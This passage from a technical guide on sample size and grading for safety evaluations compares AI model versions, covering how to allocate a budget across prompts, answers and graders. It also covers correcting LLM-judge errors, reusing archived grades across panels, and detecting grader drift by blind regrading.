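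Alpha is not exactly ρ, because it depends on how the analyst weighs large and small disagreements and counts a consistently strict annotator as a source of disagreement. Alpha is low for GPT-5 largely because most of GPT-5's answers were harmless or only mildly harmful, so one-step disagreements are large relative to the real differences between answers. The low value doesn't mean the annotators were careless. They gave exactly the same grade 62% of the time, compared with 79% for GPT-4o, and Gwet's AC2, another measure of agreement, was 0.93 for GPT-5 and 0.95 for GPT-4o.

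For planning, alpha is still closer than AC2 to what the evaluator needs, because alpha and ρ both compare the differences between answers with the total variation. It is better to calculate γ directly from pilot answers that two or more people have rated.

OpenAI's number of reviewers varied from three to five, which changes the design effect slightly. *The ThRombolysis in UnconTrolled Hypertension (TRUTH) protocol* gives a formula by Kerry and Bland that adds a term for unequal cluster sizes. If three, four and five reviewers are equally common and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 2.58 instead of 2.5, so the variation makes little difference.

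### Prompts, answers or graders

An evaluator with a fixed budget can spend it on new prompts, more answers to each prompt, or more grades for each answer. The best mix depends on how much of the variance comes from prompts, answers and grades, and on what each costs.

Suppose a paired comparison needs 800 prompts with one answer per version and one grade per answer. Of the variance, 30% comes from differences between prompts in how the update changed the model, 40% from variation between answers to the same prompt, and 30% from the graders. With a answers per version and g grades per answer, the number of prompts needed is

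800 × (0.3 + 0.4/a + 0.3/(a·g))

More answers reduce the last two terms, but more grades reduce only the last one. The table gives the total cost if an answer costs 10 cents and a human grade costs $2. One column assumes that a red teamer writes each prompt for $10, and the other assumes that suitable prompts are free.

| Answers per version | Grades per answer | Prompts | Cost with $10 prompts | Cost with free prompts |
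|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 800 | $11,400 | $3,400 |
| 1 | 3 | 640 | $14,200 | $7,800 |
| 2 | 1 | 520 | $9,600 | $4,400 |
| 2 | 2 | 460 | $12,100 | $7,500 |
| 4 | 1 | 380 | $10,200 | $6,400 |

If prompts are free, using a new prompt for every answer is best. If they cost $10 each, collecting two answers per prompt is cheapest. A second grade of the same answer isn't worth paying for in either case, because a grade for a new answer costs only 10 cents more and averages out variation in both the answers and the grading.

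With a model grader that costs 2 cents per grade and prompts that cost $10 each, about ten answers per prompt are best, and the total falls to about $3,700. Wang found that repeated answers are often valuable because, in most of the tests, variation between answers to the same question added more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions did. On HumanEval, averaging many answers reduced the smallest detectable difference from 8 points to between 2 and 4.

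Extra grades become worthwhile when an answer is expensive to generate, as with a long agent task. If one run costs $25, collecting three human grades per run instead of one reduces the total cost by about 10%.

This calculation assumes that graders' errors are unrelated from one answer to the next, but a strict grader is strict about every answer. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), the best number of raters per item for a set of toxicity ratings rose from 9 to 20 when the simulation accounted for each rater's behaviour across items.

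The evaluator can remove most of this problem by having the same person grade both answers to a prompt. The grader's strictness then affects both grades and largely cancels out when they are compared. OpenAI's reviewers graded both answers, but they saw them together, which may have led them to rate each answer relative to the other. If each answer needs to be graded independently, the evaluator should mix the answers up and show them one at a time.

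### How random grading errors weaken the comparison

Random errors don't favour either version, but they make the two sets of grades more alike. Suppose a grader guesses on a share e of the transcripts, and that the guesses follow the pooled distribution of grades from both versions. A guess then contains no information about which version wrote the answer, and the distance of p from 0.5 shrinks to 1 − e times its true value:

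observed p − ½ = (1 − e)·(true p − ½)

The pooled distribution stays the same, so the null variance does too, and the required sample size grows by a factor of 1/(1 − e)². The table applies this to the GPT shares, assuming the shares have no error and the transcripts are independent.

| Share of guesses | Observed p | Transcripts per version |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.526 | 1,033 |
| 10% | 0.524 | 1,275 |
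| 20% | 0.521 | 1,614 |
| 30% | 0.518 | 2,108 |

Errors also weaken the correlation between the two grades on a shared prompt, so pairing saves less.

With a harmless/harmful label, the shrinkage depends on the grader's sensitivity, the share of harmful answers it recognises, and its specificity, the share of harmless answers it passes. If both are the same for the two versions, the observed difference in harmful shares equals the true difference multiplied by

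J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

J can be low even when a grader agrees with most human labels. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, GPT-5 graded 1,250 responses in four harm categories and matched the human harmful/harmless labels in 94% of cases. But only 146 of the 5,000 human labels were harmful. GPT-5 correctly flagged 70 of these and wrongly flagged 233 harmless cases, which gives a sensitivity of 48%, a specificity of 95% and a J of 0.43. If an update halved the share of harmful answers from 6% to 3%, an evaluator would need about 750 answers per version to detect the change with perfect grades, and about 5,900 with this grader.

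### Correcting a model grader's errors

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct the share that a model grader reports. They have people label a smaller calibration set, use it to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity, and then calculate

corrected share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / J

The formula here gives the share of harmful answers, while Lee and colleagues' version gives the share of correct ones. Their confidence interval includes uncertainty from both the main sample and the calibration set. They also show how to divide the human labels between the two true categories to make the interval as short as possible. An appendix extends the method to rating scales.

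The correction removes bias but doesn't restore lost power. If the grader is equally accurate for both versions, dividing by J enlarges the difference between the versions and its standard deviation by the same factor, so the corrected comparison is no more significant than the raw one.

Unequal accuracy is a more serious problem because it can create a difference where none exists. Suppose 5% of both versions' answers are harmful and the grader flags 80% of them. It also wrongly flags 2% of the old version's harmless answers, which are mostly plain refusals, and 5% of the new version's, which discuss the topic in general terms. The observed harmful shares are then 5.9% and 8.75%. With 2,000 answers per version, this false difference is 3.5 standard errors from zero, and a larger sample would make it look even more certain.

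A similar problem could arise with o3's refusals and GPT-5's partial answers. Microsoft's researchers found that when GPT-5 graded responses, educational or explanatory framing accounted for 47% of its errors and superficially alarming words for another 43%. In OpenAI's study, the human reviewers saw no safety policy and still rated GPT-5 as safer, so the model graders' preference for GPT-5 was probably not only the result of such errors.

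Using one calibration set for both versions doesn't solve the problem. In the invented example, correcting both shares with the old version's error rates would increase the false difference from 2.9 to 3.7 percentage points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which a shared correction reversed the result. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions with known answers. With Mistral Large as the grader, J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. With Gemma 4 31B as the grader, J was 0.18 and 0.53. Each grader's accuracy on one model was a poor guide to its accuracy on the other. On mathematics questions, the values were higher and closer together, and the corrections worked fairly well.

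Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and reporting both values and their difference. If J is low, the evaluator should treat every corrected estimate with caution. If the two values clearly differ, the evaluator shouldn't use the same calibration set for both models. In Fiedler's simulations, a method called PPI++ was more reliable. It averages the human labels for one model's answers, then adjusts that average by the difference between the grader's average verdict on all the answers and its average on the labelled ones.

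Calibration can require many human labels when harm is rare. Suppose 5% of answers are harmful and an evaluator wants 100 harmful answers from each version to estimate sensitivity. The evaluator would have to label about 2,000 randomly chosen answers per version. With that many human labels, it may be simpler to compare the versions on those labels directly.

An easier check can reveal problems in the analysis itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a test on two samples from the same model, so any difference it detects is a false alarm. With four answers per prompt, an evaluator can compare two of the old version's answers with the other two, using the main comparison's grader and test. If these comparisons give significant results much more than 5% of the time, the analysis is probably counting related grades as independent. The check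 can't detect a grader that is less accurate on the new version's style, so it doesn't replace the human labels.

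## Grades from two different panels: reusing the old version's results

Evaluators often already have graded transcripts from the old version and need to collect them only from the new one. Ford and colleagues, for example, had 17 people grade the older models in their first phase and 12 people grade the successors' answers to the same prompts in the second. Reusing the old grades can nearly halve the number of new transcripts an evaluator needs, but only if both panels use the harm scale in the same way.

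### When one version costs more to grade

Reusing old grades is an extreme case of unequal costs. Suppose an old-version transcript costs c₁ to generate and grade, and a new-version one costs c₂. The reasoning behind Neyman allocation then applies to each dollar instead of each transcript. One more dollar spent on old transcripts reduces the variance of the estimated p by about σ₁²/(c₁·n₁²), and one more spent on new ones reduces it by about σ₂²/(c₂·n₂²). The best split makes the two reductions equal:

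n₁ / n₂ = (σ₁/√c₁) / (σ₂/√c₂)

Each version's sample size is therefore proportional to its placement SD divided by the square root of its cost per transcript. This rule is exact for the Brunner-Munzel test in large samples. For the rank test, the formula of Happ and colleagues includes the null variance, which moves the best ratio of old to new transcripts between the ratio from this rule and √(c₂/c₁). Costs therefore matter as much as before, but κ matters less.

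GPT-4o's answers could cost less to grade than GPT-5's, because many are standard refusals that take seconds to grade, while GPT-5 almost never gives one. If a GPT-4o answer costs $1 to grade and a GPT-5 answer costs $4, the Brunner-Munzel test with equal groups needs 1,036 answers from each model for 80% power, at a cost of $5,180. The cheapest split with the same power takes 1,590 answers from GPT-4o and 737 from GPT-5. It uses more transcripts but costs about $4,540, a saving of 12%.

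A difference in spread can offset a difference in cost. If the new version's placements were twice as variable and its transcripts cost four times as much, it would be best to collect the same number of transcripts from each version.

*Optimal allocations for two treatment comparisons* (Moerbeek, 2021) calculates the best split for clinical trials with ordinal outcomes and proportional odds. In most of the scenarios, the more expensive treatment should get about 41% of the patients if it costs twice as much as the other, and about 30% if it costs five times as much. An even split is about 97% as efficient as the best one in the first case and about 87% in the second. These figures agree closely with the square-root rule. The main exceptions occurred when outcomes were concentrated at both ends of the scale and the treatment effect was large.

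So even a fourfold difference in cost is a weak reason to give up shared prompts. At the correlation estimated earlier for the GPT models, a paired comparison would need about 800 prompts and cost $4,000 at these prices.

### How much an archive saves

The rule is to use all the old grades when they are free, but a larger archive reduces only the old version's part of the variance. The next table assumes that κ is 1 and that an even design would need 1,000 transcripts from each version.

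| Old transcripts per new one | New transcripts needed | Old transcripts needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 750 | 1,500 | 2,250 |
| 3 | 667 | 2,000 | 2,667 |
| 5 | 600 | 3,000 | 3,600 |
| 10 | 550 | 5,500 | 6,050 |
| Unlimited | 500 | – | – |

Using two old transcripts per new one achieves half of the possible saving, and going from five to ten saves only 50 more new transcripts. Even with unlimited old grades, the evaluator still needs κ²/(1 + κ²) of the new transcripts that an even design requires. That fraction is half if the two versions' placements are equally variable, 46% for the GPT pair, and 80% if the new version's placements are twice as variable as the old one's. Splits this uneven can distort the rank test's false-alarm rate, so the Brunner-Munzel test is the safer choice with an archive.

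In the table's example, a comparison using an archive of 500 or fewer transcripts could never reach the target power, however many new transcripts the evaluator added. Appen's archive has 11,852 GPT-4o ratings, but they cover only 726 answers and are equivalent to about 770 independent ratings, so its effective size is much nearer this limit. With 770 old transcripts, an unpaired comparison would need roughly 1,700 new ones from GPT-5.

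By contrast, clinical trials with uneven groups usually assign more patients to the experimental treatment. *Statistical Considerations for Trials in Adjuvant Treatment of Colorectal Cancer* recommends this when doctors already know a lot about the control treatment, because the trial then gathers more information about the new one. It estimates that a 2:1 split requires 10–15% more patients than an equal split. *Does nirsevimab prevent lower respiratory infections caused by respiratory syncytial virus?* gives increases of 12% for 2:1 and 33% for 3:1, in line with the totals in the table, and adds that a larger experimental group makes rare side effects easier to detect.

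Relying on an archive has the opposite effect. A new failure that occurs in one answer in 500 has an 86% chance of appearing at least once among 1,000 new transcripts, but only 63% among 500. An evaluator worried about unfamiliar failures may want more new transcripts than the severity comparison requires.

An old-version sample is more useful when several comparisons share it. With m candidate updates, each old transcript counts in m comparisons, so the effort it takes per comparison falls to 1/m. By the square-root rule, the old sample should then be √m times as large as each new one. *Pearls and perils of an implantable defibrillator trial using a common control* gives the same ratio, 1:1:1.4, for two treatments and a shared control group. Four updates would need 750 transcripts each and 1,500 from the old version, or 4,500 in total. Collecting a separate old sample for each update would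 take 8,000 for the same precision. The drawback of sharing is that chance error in the old sample affects all four comparisons. If that sample happens to be unusually mild, all four updates will look worse than they are.

### When a stricter panel looks like a worse model

Reusing the old version's grades reduces the grading work, but the comparison is valid only if both panels grade by the same standard. If the second panel is stricter, the new version will seem more harmful even if the two versions are equally harmful.

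A small difference in strictness between the panels would be enough to produce the GPT pair's p of 0.526, even if the two versions were equally harmful. Suppose both panels graded answers with GPT-4o's true mix of severity, but the second panel gave grade 2 to about one in 13 of the answers that the first would consider harmless. That would give p = 0.526 while changing the grades of only 6% of all answers, at the boundary where Appen's annotators disagreed most often. A second panel that was stricter across the whole scale would also give p = 0.526 if its odds of giving a worse grade were 35% higher at every cutoff between grades.

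Collecting more transcripts doesn't correct for this shift in grading. Even if both versions gave identical answers, the shift would produce a significant result about 80% of the time with 1,033 transcripts per version, and almost always with 5,000.

Ford and colleagues' mixed model gives an idea of how much panels differ by chance. On its scale, annotators' strictness has a standard deviation of 0.60. The model for refusals lists 29 participants, which is the sum of the two panels, so apparently nobody graded in both phases. The difference in average strictness between random panels of 17 and 12 people then has a standard deviation of

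0.60 × √(1/17 + 1/12) = 0.23

The published standard error is 0.06 for the comparison of GPT-4o with Pixtral 12B, where one panel graded both models, and 0.24 for the comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-5, where each model had a different panel. Nearly all of the uncertainty in the second comparison comes from who did the grading. Reducing the panels' contribution to the standard error to 0.06 would take about 200 graders in each phase.

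A 35% rise in the odds corresponds to roughly 0.42 on the mixed model's scale, where effects are larger because the model compares answers to the same prompt. That is 1.9 standard deviations of the difference between panels. Two random panels would differ by at least this much about 6% of the time, so the overall p of 0.526 is not quite significant once the comparison allows for the change of panel. The calculation covers only chance differences in who was on each panel, not any change in training or instructions between the phases, which could have moved all the graders in the same direction.

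Trial statisticians face the same problem when they reuse data on control patients from earlier trials, and they often discount those data by adding a variance for differences between trials. In a similar calculation for the GPT models, the difference between panels adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.014 to the estimated p, however many transcripts the archive holds. The whole archive therefore gives no more information than about 250 old transcripts graded by the current panel would.

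Other results from the same two panels can help separate a change in grading from a change in the model. A stricter second panel would have raised the grades of all four successors, but the odds of any harm were multiplied by 1.52 for GPT and by 0.81 for Qwen. If the change of panel multiplied both families' odds by the same amount, its effect cancels out when they are compared, and GPT's odds rose by a factor of about 1.9 relative to Qwen's. Strictness also can't explain why GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4o on prompts with images but better on text-only ones.

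The severe grades are harder to interpret. The share of extremely harmful ratings fell in all four families, and the share of mildly harmful ones rose in three. Real improvements in all four could produce this pattern, but so could a second panel reluctant to use the top of the scale. GPT had the largest proportional fall, so reluctance alone probably doesn't explain it. Still, the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

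### Changes in model graders

With a model grader, grades don't depend on which people happen to be on the panel, but updating the grader or changing its instructions can shift every grade at once.

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same answers to 400 harmful requests using twelve versions of a grading prompt, all with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers graded harmful varied by 24.2 percentage points, from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's share varied by only 2.1 points. With harmless/harmful labels, a 5.2-point difference between two identical versions is enough to give p = 0.526. Most of the variation came from requests for copyrighted text. For chemical and biological requests, the share varied by 4.3 points. Zhang had no human labels, so the study doesn't show which wording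 was most accurate.

Updates to the grading model can have effects at least as large. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) found that when models reviewed scientific papers, newer versions accepted far fewer than older ones. The gap stayed between 43 and 79 percentage points when the researchers changed the instructions or the software that ran the model.

Newer graders are not always stricter, though. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve models scored 977 student essays from 0 to 1,000. The average score changed by 19 to 133 points in all five comparisons of an older grader with a newer one. Three newer graders were stricter and two were more lenient. Someone who used the older grader for last year's essays and the newer one for this year's could therefore report a 133-point decline even if the quality of the essays had not changed.

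An average may also not show other changes in how a grader scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports that an update may move all scores up or down, change which items score higher than others, or make the grader stop distinguishing between items. After one update, Mistral Small gave 93% of research proposals the same score, although it still wrote a different explanation for each. Subtracting a constant from the new scores can correct only a uniform shift. The newer version of Gemma was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so no single correction worked.

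### Regrading old transcripts blind

The remedy is to have the current graders regrade a random sample of the old transcripts. The evaluator removes model names and dates and shuffles the sample in with the new transcripts. Each grader should receive a similar mix of both versions, so that differences in strictness between graders largely cancel out. Graders may still recognise a version by its style, but they should not know which transcripts already have grades.

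*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses this logic to monitor AI products. The current grader regularly regrades a fixed set of items that already have human labels. A change in the product can't affect those items, so if their grades change, the grader must have changed.

The simplest analysis ignores the archive and compares only the current panel's grades. This removes the difference between panels, but in the table's example it needs 1,000 regraded transcripts and 1,000 new ones. The evaluator may need fewer if they convert the archived grades, using the regraded sample to see how often the current panel changes each old grade to another. For example, if the current panel gives grade 2 to 8% of the regraded answers that the old panel graded 1, the evaluator moves 8% of all the archive's grade-1 answers to grade 2. The converted archive estimates how the current panel would have graded all the old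 transcripts.

The size of the sample depends on r, here the correlation between an old transcript's placement under the current panel and the placement that its archived grade predicts. With m regraded transcripts and a very large archive, the old version contributes σ₁²·(1 − r²)/m to the variance. If both kinds of grade cost the same and κ is 1, the evaluator should regrade √(1 − r²) old transcripts for each new one. This gives the following numbers for the same example:

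| Correlation (r) | Old transcripts to regrade | New transcripts | Grades to pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 808 | 933 | 1,741 |
| 0.8 | 480 | 800 | 1,280 |
| 0.9 | 313 | 718 | 1,031 |

If the two panels' grades of the same transcripts have a correlation r of 0.8, regrading about 60 old transcripts for every 100 new ones reduces the number of new grades needed by 36%. Li compared a model grader's scores with its replacement's scores on the same items and found correlations from 0.46 for verbosity to 0.91 for factual accuracy. An evaluator who doesn't know r can estimate it from the first hundred or so regraded transcripts and then decide how many more to grade.

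A smaller sample is enough to check for a large shift in grading. To have an 80% chance of detecting a grading shift as large as the version difference the study is looking for, the evaluator needs about 1 − r times as many transcripts as the even design uses per version. For the GPT pair, that is about 200 transcripts when r is 0.8. In Sunkavalli's study, regrading 20 essays would usually have revealed four of the five grader changes, but detecting the smallest would have required about 100. Li needed 200 regularly regraded items to detect a subtle change reliably, and detected it in only 7% of runs with a set of 50 regraded less often.

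Using the archived grades unchanged can bias the comparison even if they pass such a check. A grading shift half as large as the one the check is designed to detect would go unnoticed about 70% of the time. It is better to correct the archived grades using the regraded sample, whether or not the shift is statistically significant, and to include the correction's uncertainty in the result.

The sample should also be random. Zhang and Yang tested each grader on 48 selected proposals and on a larger pool. The newer Gemma was stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on the selected proposals but only 0.11 on the pool. For the update from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the change was smaller on the selected proposals (0.45) than on the pool (0.73). An evaluator who wants more severe transcripts can draw extra ones from the higher archived grades, as long as the analysis weights each archived grade by its share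 of the archive.

With a model grader, regrading the whole archive is usually simplest. At 2 cents per grade, regrading 10,000 old transcripts costs $200, and the archive then reduces the number of new transcripts needed by the amount shown in the first table. Using the original grader on the new transcripts would also work, but providers withdraw old models. One of Sunkavalli's graders became unavailable partway through the study.

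Regrading the old transcripts can't reveal every problem with a grader. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged grader can agree less with people when the material it grades changes. Its grades for the old transcripts would still stay the same, so people have to grade a random sample of the new ones too.
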